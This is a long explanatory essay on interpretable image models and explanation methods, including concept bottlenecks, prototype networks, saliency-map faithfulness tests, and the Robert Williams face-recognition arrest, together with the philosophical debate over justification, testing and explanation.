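*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose reasoning can be read and which grades arthritis in knee X-rays. A convolutional network estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small second network turns these estimates into a grade.

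Here is an invented version for the patient whose chest X-ray was flagged. It has three concepts, each with a value from 0 to 1, and flags a lesion if the final score is above 0:

| | Network's value | Weight | Contribution | Contribution if the edge is smooth |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Rounded shadow | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Irregular edge | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Calcium deposits | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
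| Constant | | | −4 | −4 |
| **Score** | | | **1.6** | **−1.6** |

The patient learns that the irregular edge contributed most. She asks a radiologist to look at it, and he finds that the edge is smooth. He changes the edge's value from 0.8 to 0, the score falls to −1.6, and the flag disappears. If he had instead lowered the rounded shadow from 0.9 to 0.6, the score would have been 0.7 and the flag would have stayed. She can also work out that the decision would be reversed if the edge's value fell below 0.4. This is a counterfactual in words that a doctor can check against the picture.

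The table does not show why the network gave the edge a value of 0.8, because that value still comes from an ordinary convolutional network. But a person can judge the edge independently, which makes the decision much easier to contest than a flag produced directly from pixels. Concept methods applied after training do not allow such a simple correction, because the network was not built to base its decision on the concepts alone.

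Koh and colleagues simulated corrections on the knee X-rays by replacing the network's concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### What else a concept's value may carry

The correction makes sense only if the value for "irregular edge" depends on the edge alone. Suppose it also rises when the X-ray comes from a portable machine, which hospitals often use for very sick patients. Setting the value to 0 would still produce −1.6 but would also remove evidence about the machine that the radiologist never meant to dispute. Researchers call such extra information *leakage*.

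In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave simple classifiers only the concepts that people had recorded for each image in CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept networks exceed 70%. The records are noisy, since a single online worker labelled each photograph, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses. These limitations could explain some of the gap, but it is too large to assume they explain all of it.

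In one popular variant, the concept embedding model, each concept has a displayed value and a longer list of numbers that a user would not see. The model identified the right species 76.9% of the time, but a simple classifier that had only the displayed values was right 69.7% of the time. The model's predictions therefore relied partly on information in the hidden numbers.

The displayed values also contained information beyond what their names describe. When Saralajew and colleagues allowed each value to depend on only a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy with which they could identify the species from the values fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the values for wings and tails came mostly from the bird's head. This happened because the training labels were identical for every photograph of a species, whether or not the wing was visible, so the network could predict all the labels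 well by recognising the species from its head.

The network relied less on the head when each photograph had its own labels. Radiologists had labelled each knee X-ray separately, so the bird results probably overstate the problem for the X-rays. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage does not harm a network's performance when the list of concepts is incomplete. Leakage is worse for the patient, because she cannot dispute something that is not on her list.

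Some bottlenecks restrict nothing at all. Many recent ones attach a list of concepts to an existing image network, using weighted sums for both steps. Let A be the weights that turn the network's features into concepts, and B the weights that turn concepts into answers:

answer = B × (A × features) = (B × A) × features

Two consecutive weighted sums are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the second step can largely undo the first. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on photographs from 100 classes stayed above 85%. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that random combinations of features did about as well as the same number of named concepts. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept names are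 meaningful.

When Tapli and colleagues added a step that is not a weighted sum, the choice of concepts did affect accuracy. This step removes the algebraic shortcut, but a concept's value could still be based on the wrong part of the image.

### Who names the concepts

Good labels are expensive. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues needed radiologists to assess ten features as well as the grade. They argue that the extra labels can reduce the number of images needed, since one version of their network matched an ordinary one while using about a quarter of the data. An organisation with few scans, but with doctors willing to label them, might well find the extra work worthwhile.

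Other researchers generate the concepts automatically. A language model lists concepts that might be relevant, and a model trained on pictures and captions estimates whether each one is present in an image. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) notes that these systems still do worse than standard image networks and that the machine-made labels can be unreliable.

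In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) name the patterns their model uses only as the last step. Their program first extracts thousands of unnamed patterns from an existing network. It then picks them one at a time, choosing the pattern that best accounts for the remaining differences between the new model and an ordinary black-box classifier. A few dozen patterns are often enough. On six image collections, including one of skin lesions, the new model's accuracy was close to the black box's or better.

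This greatly reduces the work, because people can check a few dozen names but often can't label every image. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check them, partly because a pattern with a sensible name may reflect a coincidence in the data. A model that learns from a black box could also pick up its flaws.

### Replacing only the last layer

A hospital may be able to get a prototype network without building a new one. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) shows that an ordinary convolutional network can already be treated as a prototype network. Each class score in a network like DenseNet-121 can be written as the average match between the cells of the final feature map and that class's list of weights, using the same reordering as the class activation map. If we call that list of weights a prototype, the network is self-explaining by definition.

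Renaming the weights does not make them any easier to read, and they are poor examples of their classes. Their similarity to the images of their own class was only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore replace only the last layer. For each class, they run the training images through the network and group the lists of averages with *k-means*, a procedure that finds k central points and assigns every item to the nearest one. These central points become the prototypes, and a new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. Suppose there are only two feature maps, with averages of 1 and 0.5 for a new photograph. If the nearest husky prototype is at (1.2, 0.5) and the nearest shih-tzu prototype is at (1, 2), the distances are 0.2 and 1.5, so the photograph is classified as a husky. The explanation can show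 training images close to that prototype.

They also tried a finer version that applies k-means to individual cells. Each cell goes to its nearest centre, and the class whose centres attract the most cells wins. This divides the image into regions, each with a matching patch from the training data. Adding cells from earlier layers makes the regions more detailed. These are the accuracies for ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on unseen images:

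| | Handwritten digits | Everyday photographs | Birds |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Ordinary last layer | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| k-means on whole images | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| k-means on cells, last block of layers | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| k-means on cells, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Replacing the last layer barely reduces accuracy. Providing the most detailed explanations reduces it much more, by 26 percentage points for birds. Boubekki and Clemmensen report a "slight reduction" in their summary, but that is a fair description only for the digits.

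The version that is easier to build also explains the least. It makes the final comparison readable but leaves all the layers that produce the averages unchanged. The k-means version is also a new classifier. Even if it is about as accurate as the old one, it may disagree with it about a particular patient, so a hospital could not use it to explain a flag that the old one had raised.

### How large the accuracy gap is

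Rudin's claim that prototype networks are approximately as accurate as ordinary ones fits the tests by Chen and colleagues. On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the six ordinary networks it was built on, and it was more accurate than two of them. On full photographs, single prototype networks were only 73% to 76% accurate. Combining three raised accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best ordinary competitor.

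The results in the table above are less favourable, with ProtoPNet almost 13 points behind the ordinary network on birds and more than 13 behind on everyday photographs. Newer designs may have closed the gap. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, report that their design beat the corresponding ordinary networks on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. OPAL reserves a few feature maps for each class and makes all the maps compete for every cell, so that each specialises in a different part. Its prototypes are fixed in advance and aren't linked to stored patches, so its explanation marks regions of the new image without showing what they resemble.

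The accuracy of concept networks varies more with the task. For the knee X-rays, the best versions were slightly more accurate than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 of a grade compared with 0.441. The task suited them because radiologists determine the grade from the same features. For birds, the standard network misidentified 17.5%, and the concept networks between 19.9% and 24.3%. The most accurate concept network was trained on both steps together, with little weight on getting the concepts right. This helped its accuracy, but correcting its concepts did not improve its answers, so it lacked much of the benefit the design is meant to provide.

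Accuracy on unfamiliar images also matters. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one type of place in training and another in the test. The standard network's error rose to 63%, compared with about 48% for the concept networks. A concept network might therefore be better for a patient at a hospital that did not supply the training data, although an artificial test with birds is weak evidence for that.

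There is also little evidence of a general rule that better networks must be harder to read. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers and found no correlation between how well people could interpret their features and how well the networks performed. But six is a small sample, and it included no networks built around prototypes or concepts. How much performance a readable network gives up seems to depend mostly on whether people can name the features that matter. People can do this for arthritis but largely cannot for faces, and Koh and colleagues cite face recognition as a field where ordinary deep networks overtook an early concept-based system. The courier and the suspect are therefore unlikely to get a list of concepts to dispute.

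Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. For images, both rules depend on who builds the alternative and who decides that it is interpretable. A provider could swap in a k-means layer, lose half a point of accuracy and declare its network readable. A provider that preferred its black box could train a prototype network carelessly and report the poor result. With ResNet-34 as the base, Chen and colleagues got 79.2% accuracy from ProtoPNet on bird images, while Boubekki and Clemmensen got 66.4%. Differences in set-up may explain much of that gap, but a regulator who saw only one of the figures would form a very different estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a network readable than one who saw the other.

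## The case for justification, testing and appeal instead of explanation

If nobody can name the features that lead a network to score two faces as similar, the courier and the suspect may never get an explanation of their scores that they can understand. Several philosophers and doctors think people in their position could do without one. In their view, an organisation owes the people it affects good grounds for relying on a system and a working way to challenge its results, but can leave the question of how the system produces those results to engineers.

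### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. But some well-explained treatments did serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials showed the theory was false.

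London concludes that where medical knowledge is this patchy, tested accuracy matters more than an account of the mechanism. If a hospital chose a readable network that missed more tumours than an opaque one, some patients' health would suffer. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers should test it on data from varied settings, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' outcomes. Hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

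The failure of the X-ray network at Stanford Hospital supports his view. Counting the missed cases was enough to reveal the failure, and a heat map would not have shown that the threshold was badly placed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly treats opacity in medical models as a problem only insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the models work on new cases or to help clinicians make good decisions with them.

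But a system can pass a test that doesn't match how it will be used. London discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk, which was correct because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this danger, because the pattern made the predictions more accurate. London reasonably blames the mismatch between the prediction and its use, which a trial of that use could have exposed. But the researchers noticed the pattern by reading a simpler model trained on the same data.

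### Causes and reasons

Maya Krishnan (2020) doubts that there is a black box problem. According to Pedeferri (2021), whose *Against Interpretability* summarises her paper of the same name, she first objects that "interpretable" is too vague to serve as a requirement. It means roughly "understandable", but people disagree about whether they need to understand the prediction, the network's inner workings or the justification for the prediction. She also points out that a cause is not a justification. For example, someone who asks a person why they gave an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired.

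Krishnan mainly argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and that there may be better ways to reach those goals. For example, an auditor who suspects that a face search works worse for Black people can test it without looking inside the network, by running it on photographs of people whose identities are known and comparing the rates of false matches by race.

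In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that a heat map can reassure a doctor about an individual patient without good grounds. The map marks part of an image but doesn't show what the network responded to there, so the doctor is likely to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. They still see a use for such methods in examining how a network behaves over many images, but for decisions about one patient they would rely on thorough testing.

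Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the *motivating reason* that led to a decision from the *normative reason* that makes it right. In their example, an algorithm puts a man called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. They think that a formula from LIME would not justify his place, and that he is owed a defence of it based on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how he compares with the others in the queue.

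They also imagine a perfectly readable algorithm that reduces a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule would only make people trust it less. Readability does not make a decision right, although in this example it lets people see that the decision is wrong.

The kidney queue suits their argument because it requires a moral choice about who should go first. A face match or a flag on an X-ray is a factual claim, and the only good reason to believe it is evidence that the network is usually right in such cases. For the patient and the suspect, then, justification is largely a matter of testing the network.

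### A loan refusal with reasons

Lending falls in between, since a bank predicts whether someone will repay and also chooses how much risk to accept. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations fail borrowers. Telling a 55-year-old that her age contributed 40% to the refusal of her loan may satisfy a bank's compliance department, but she can do little with the number. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction".

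The alternative is *justifiable AI*, which builds on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how scientists arrive at a theory and how they defend it. Courts already make a similar distinction. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument, but she does not have to provide a record of her brain activity. If she consults an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score from an outside supplier should have to meet at least the same standard.

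For example, a bank refusing a loan could write to the applicant that she has €900 a month after rent and other debts, that the repayments would be €700, and that it lends only to people who would have at least €400 left. She could check each figure. If the bank had overstated her rent, she could contest the decision. Otherwise, she could ask for a smaller loan with repayments of €500.

But every statement in the letter could be true even if her score depended mainly on her address. An outsider could test for this without examining the model's inner workings. If the bank lends to plenty of people who would have only €200 left, the rule in the letter cannot be the full reason for refusing her.

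Babic and colleagues would worry less about the real cause of a decision. They compare a justification with an appeal in an American court, where the higher court reviews the trial judge's stated reasons and ignores what may actually have influenced him. In a footnote they allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe. A credit score that depends on forbidden grounds is a similar case. The Finnish applicant whom Svea Ekonomi refused won his case because he learned what had gone into his score, and a well-argued letter about his finances could have hidden those inputs. Such a letter would also fall short of the GDPR where Article 22 applies, since the EU's judges require an account of the principles "actually applied".

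Górski does allow for technical methods. Staff could use them to find out what influenced the score, then put the result into a form the applicant can act on. The letter would then reflect the actual influences on the score more closely, but only if the methods report the model's behaviour correctly. Justification was meant to avoid that dependence.

Who writes the letter also matters. Górski is working on having language models draft justifications, constrained by logical rules. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating the task because they think moral judgement should stay with people. A more practical worry is that language models can produce a justification for almost anything. GPT-4o produced a connection between French fries and a picture of matchsticks, and a model used to defend a bank's refusal will probably produce a respectable reason whatever the real cause was.

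### Whether machines face a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often demand more of algorithms than of people. Human decision-making is opaque too. A loan officer can give reasons, but she may not know what really swayed her, and nobody can check. If her reasons are good enough, the same kind should be good enough from a machine. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that people can easily interpret, even when there is no complete and faithful account of the network to support them.

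Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, such as automated transport. Networks differ from people in at least three ways that support holding them to a higher standard.

People make mistakes that other people can anticipate. A radiologist can guess how a colleague might have misread a shadow, because she could have misread it in the same way. She would not guess that the file format had affected a network's result, as it did when Hoffmann and colleagues tested one on compressed photographs of birds. A biased model can also harm more people than a biased loan officer, who affects only her own customers, because the model's errors recur at every bank that uses it.

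The third difference is that engineers can examine a network in ways they cannot examine a person. They can run it a thousand times on slightly altered pictures, without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. It seems reasonable to ask for checks that take little effort and are possible only with machines. But the ability to run these checks also weakens the case for requiring explanations. People ask a judge for reasons partly because they cannot rerun the trial with a different defendant, and they depend less on reasons when they can rerun a decision.

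A higher standard of testing for machines is therefore easy to defend, but a demand for a complete account of the mechanism is harder to defend because no human could meet it. Blackman, reviewing the arguments about medical AI, finds the case against black boxes that act alone compelling, but argues that it does not extend to all medical AI that lacks explanations. On that basis, the courier's app needs explanations more than the patient's X-ray software does, provided that her radiologist really reads the image.

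### What a good average leaves out

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with powerful institutions. They need to know the rules in advance so they can plan, and afterwards they need to be able to spot mistakes and hold someone responsible. Tom could agree that the kidney queue is morally sound and still be in the wrong place in it because a clerk entered the wrong blood type. Assuring him that the queue is fair would not help him find the error.

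Test results have a similar limitation because they describe groups. Suppose that a network is right about 95% of 1,000 X-rays, and that the hospital took some of them with a portable machine (the numbers are invented):

| | X-rays | Mistakes | Error rate |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Fixed machine | 900 | 20 | 2% |
| Portable machine | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall figure would badly mislead a patient who was too ill to leave her bed and so had her X-ray on the portable machine. Better testing can solve this once somebody thinks to separate the results by machine. But testers can divide patients by age, posture, scanner, file format and countless other things, and knowing what the network responds to helps them pick the divisions that matter. Even critics of explanations can accept using them for this purpose. If a heat map is often bright over the label "portable",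 testers know to compare patients X-rayed on the portable machine with the others.

An appeal may also need an explanation, which is why the EU's judges tied explanation to contesting, but the need varies a great deal. If the courier appeals, a member of staff can compare his selfie with his stored photograph and see that they show the same man. The courier does not have to know why the network failed. But nobody can tell by looking at a loan applicant whether she will repay, so a reviewer with the same file and the same score will probably confirm the refusal unless the applicant can point to something wrong. An appeal without an explanation can therefore work when a person can check the result independently, but it is nearly useless when the score is the only evidence.

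Babic and colleagues think post-hoc explanations are bound to fail, which would leave the loan applicant with little. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues instead that a simplified explanation goes wrong only when the missing details would change what the person ought to do differently. For example, a driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, without describing most of how engines work. The argument is persuasive for an applicant who needs to know which figure to correct, but somebody still has to check that the missing details are harmless.

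Explanation and justification can also support each other. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI and can improve their accuracy. Trials with clinicians are needed to test the claim about accuracy.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop 15 months earlier. He spent about 30 hours in jail. His lawyers' *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2023) alleges that Williams was driving home from work outside the city at the time of the theft, and that the detective never checked where he had been.

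The police had run a still from the shop's camera through a face search. The footage was badly lit, a hat obscured the thief's face, and he never looked directly at the camera. The search returned Williams's photograph from an expired driving licence. The detective then put Williams's current licence photograph among five others and had a colleague show them to a security consultant for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video. She knew the lead came from face recognition and had a still from the video in front of her. After she picked Williams, the detective requested an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate any of this.

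The city never admitted liability, but the police chief at the time called the work "clearly sloppy". In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to new rules for face searches.

The line-up seemed to confirm the match but added very little. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a line-up "rigged", because a computer has already chosen the suspect for his resemblance to the thief. The effect is easy to calculate:

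odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (chance that the witness picks him if guilty ÷ chance that she picks him if innocent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a face-search lead is right one time in ten and that a witness picks a guilty man 80% of the time. If she would pick an ordinary innocent man only 10% of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 47%. But an innocent man whom the computer selected as a lookalike is much easier to mistake for the thief. If she would pick him 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 13%. This is why the police needed evidence that did not depend on his face.

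Under the settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), Detroit police may no longer make an arrest on the strength of a face-search lead and a line-up alone. They may run searches only for certain violent crimes and serious home invasions, so a shoplifting case like this one would no longer qualify. The settlement also requires several disclosures that would have been relevant to Williams:

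| Disclosure | What it would have revealed in 2020 | What the settlement requires |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Probe image (the picture used for the search) | Bad light, a hat and no frontal view of the face | The original, any edited version and a list of features that make the result less reliable |
| Candidate list | How many other people the search had suggested | A form with a space for the number of images returned, but no copy of the list |
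| Other photographs of the same person | The search had not matched his current licence photograph | The number of such photographs in the database and their dates |
| Error rate | How often leads from stills like this one are wrong | A general warning without a figure |
| Corroboration | The police had no independent evidence against him | Independent evidence, and approval from two senior officers, before an arrest |

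The corroboration rule would have helped most, because it would have stopped the arrest even if everyone had believed the match. The most telling fact about the search is probably that it missed the licence photograph. A magistrate with no technical training can see that if a search finds a man's old picture but not his recent one, the likeness may come more from that picture than from his face.

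An error rate would have helped the magistrate only if it came from similar searches. The police chief once said that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if the police used it by itself, but that was a guess. A figure from official tests could have understated the errors, because the federal study that the complaint cites used high-quality photographs. The error rate would also need to be accurate for people like Williams, who is Black. According to the complaint, the same study found that algorithms from one of the two companies recommended by Detroit's supplier misidentified Black people far more often than white people.

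A heat map would have done much less. If it had marked the mouth and cheeks as the areas that made the two pictures alike, the false match would have looked more convincing. If it had been brightest over the thief's hat, Williams's lawyers could have used it to attack the match, but the still already showed that the hat was in the way. No heat map could have shown where Williams was on the day of the theft. According to the complaint, the police also had a number plate from other thefts that the detective linked to the same man, and the plate had no connection with Williams.

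The officers and the magistrate needed these disclosures most, because they could have prevented the arrest. Detroit's investigators must now attach the search report to any request for a warrant and give the forms to the prosecutor if anyone faces charges. The ACLU expects that defence lawyers may then be able to get the forms, but the rules do not require the police to give a copy to the person they arrest.

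The only challenge available to Williams after his release was slow. He sued in April 2021, and in June 2022 a judge had to order the city to hand over evidence, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The case settled two years later.

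## Whether an explanation reports what the network did

Defenders of explaining a network after training think that a good method comes close to what the network did. Rudin expects some of these explanations to be wrong, and Babic and colleagues expect the whole approach to fail. The available evidence is indirect, because there is no list of the network's real reasons to compare with a heat map. Researchers instead change the network or the image and check whether the explanation changes when it should, or they work out what a recipient could safely conclude from the explanation.

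### Scrambling the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed the best-known check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a heat map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the first cannot have shown what the trained network had learned. In a second version, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images.

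Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but *guided backpropagation* and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values at every layer, which gives crisp outlines instead of the usual speckle. The outlines remained after the researchers scrambled the later layers, and a simple edge detector, which needs no training, produced similar pictures. People who found these maps convincing may have been seeing little more than the edges in the input image.

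Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but a pattern made by adding up the weights in an arbitrary order would also change completely if someone scrambled them.

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on both of their X-ray networks, using 200 images. They scrambled the last layer and measured how similarly the Grad-CAM maps from before and after ranked the parts of each image, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the vision transformer, so both passed. But the convolutional network was almost certain to pass, because its Grad-CAM formula directly includes the last layer's weights.

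### Heat maps at three sites

The rest of their study is a much harder test. Each network made 303,768 decisions, each on whether to flag one finding on one X-ray. The 25,554 X-rays came from three sites: Stanford Hospital, a pair of hospitals in Hanoi, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had supplied the training data.

Radiologists outlined the relevant area for 520 findings at Stanford. The brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the transformer's. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their mark fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The results varied widely by finding. The brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline for 96.4% of the enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5.3% of the cases of thickened lung lining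 in Hanoi.

A heat map can be faithful to the network and still count as a miss in these figures, which are often taken as evidence against heat maps. If the network reported an enlarged heart because it had detected a pacemaker, a faithful map would highlight the pacemaker and be counted as a miss. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object to this kind of grading for the same reason. Equally accurate models can recognise the same object from different pixels, and a method that always marked the "correct" region would hide the difference.

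Chapagai and colleagues were more interested in whether a map could warn a hospital that a decision was wrong. They summarised each map in one number:

enrichment = share of the map's brightness inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the brightness, the enrichment is 1.5. A map that is bright over the corners gets a low value. Ideally, wrong flags would have lower values than correct ones. The table compares enrichment with the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the threshold. For each, it gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

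| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 48.4% | 48.7% | 61.8% |
| Confidence | 64.6% | 60.7% | 68.5% |

For the transformer, enrichment stayed between 52% and 54% everywhere.

A weak signal can still be useful if it adds to a stronger one. The researchers therefore built an error detector from the network's confidence and how much its output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They tuned one version with enrichment and one without on NIH patients, then applied both elsewhere. Their results rule out a gain from enrichment of more than 1.1 percentage points at any site. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector 2.3 points worse on the convolutional network's flags.

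It got worse because the relation between the maps and the errors had reversed. Among flags with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP showed the same shift, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is unlikely to be the cause. Much of the shift probably came from a different mix of findings, since enrichment was close to chance within individual findings at both sites. The NIH labels were also less reliable, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably correct. A hospital that installs such a network will not know in advance whether more concentrated maps go with more errors or fewer.

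In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. If doctors had kept only the more confident half, 42.1% of the remaining flags would have been wrong, compared with 50.3% if they had kept the half with the most chest-centred maps. At the NIH, selecting flags by their maps would have been slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Maps did help in one situation, when the researchers retuned the detector with labelled cases from each outside site. Enrichment then improved the detection of *missed* findings by 2.4 to 5.2 points in three of the comparisons. But a hospital would need its own labelled cases to do this, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use those cases to reset the thresholds instead.

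None of this shows that the maps were unfaithful, and those for the convolutional network came directly from its score. But confident mistakes also rest on strong evidence, usually inside the chest, so a patient can receive a correct account of where the network found its evidence and still not know whether the flag is right. Concentration on the chest is only one way to summarise a map, and another might work better, though nobody has shown that one does.

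The three methods also disagreed. On the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP broadly agreed about which flags had chest-centred maps, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME agreed only weakly with either. On the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, and Grad-CAM differed from both. Each method may be correct about what it measures, because hiding patches and following gradients measure different things. But a patient who gets one map will probably read it as *the* reason for her flag.

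### What a gradient rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation lets its recipient rule out about the system's behaviour on other inputs. If she can rule out practically nothing that she could not rule out before, the explanation is uninformative in their sense, even if it is faithful.

Suppose that a bank approves customers whose score is above 0. It tells one customer that her score is 1 and that the score rises at a rate of 2 for every additional €1,000 in savings. She concludes that saving more is safe. The bank's formula, with x as her additional savings in thousands of euros, could be

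score = 1 − x + 0.001 × sin(3000x)

At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is −1 + 0.001 × 3000 = 2, as the bank told her. But apart from a negligible ripple, the score falls as she saves, and she loses her approval after about €1,000. She could not rely on the explanation even though it was perfectly faithful.

The proof generalises this trick to any finite number of other inputs and any smooth function that gives the customer a score of 1. There is always a gap between her data and the nearest of those inputs, so one can bend the function within that gap until its slope at her data is 2, without changing its values at the other inputs. Functions with the reported slope can therefore produce every pattern of values at those inputs that other functions can, and the gradient rules out none of them. Limiting how steep the function may be does not help, since the slope in the example stays between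 −4 and 2. Collecting more explanations does not help either, because one can bend the function separately around each input explained.

What helps is a limit on *curvature*, the rate at which the slope itself changes. In the rippled formula it reaches 9,000. Suppose that the bank can guarantee a curvature of at most 1. After an increase of x, the slope is then still at least 2 − x, and adding up these slopes gives

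score ≥ 1 + 2x − x²/2

The right-hand side stays positive up to x = 2 + √6, or about 4.45, so the customer knows she can add up to about €4,450 to her savings without losing her approval. She needs the slope as well as the guarantee, because a score of 1 could fall steeply as her savings grow.

The other methods follow the same pattern. SHAP values are informative for decision trees only once the depth is limited. A counterfactual is informative if it is the nearest one, because every closer input must then get the original decision. But the searches used in practice find a fairly close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest. The limits on an explanation card are one way to supply the missing guarantee.

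Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for all inputs only if it is already simple. If they are right, Rudin's position is considerably stronger, since post-hoc methods would work best on the models that need them least. However, their theorem covers only what a person can conclude from an explanation with certainty. A customer may reasonably think it unlikely that her bank uses a formula with a thousand tiny ripples, but that judgment doesn't count under the theorem because she cannot rule the formula out. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work and do not think that their results make explanations useless for finding bugs or exploring data.

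Their proofs also cover only tabular data, and images are likely to cause trouble. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero computes a score made of straight pieces, and its slope jumps where two pieces meet, so a strict limit on curvature does not hold. Changes too small to see can also flip an image network's answer, which suggests that its score can vary sharply over tiny distances. But Grad-CAM takes its gradients inside the network and averages them over a whole feature map, and nobody has yet worked out what the resulting heatmap rules out.

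### Training a network to have steadier explanations

If curvature is the problem, engineers could try to train it away. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show for a network with a single layer that

change in the gradient map ≤ largest curvature × (size of the weights)² × change in the image

The curvature here is that of the function the layer applies to its weighted sum. For deeper networks, they relied on experiments. They used *adversarial training*, in which a program repeatedly looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and trains the network on the changed image. They also added a step that slightly blurs the feature maps after an early layer.

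To measure faithfulness, they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. A fast fall suggests that the network needed those pixels. They also measured how much the maps changed relative to changes in the network's output, where a lower number is better. These are the results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and ImageNette, which has ten easily recognised classes:

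| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and blurring |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
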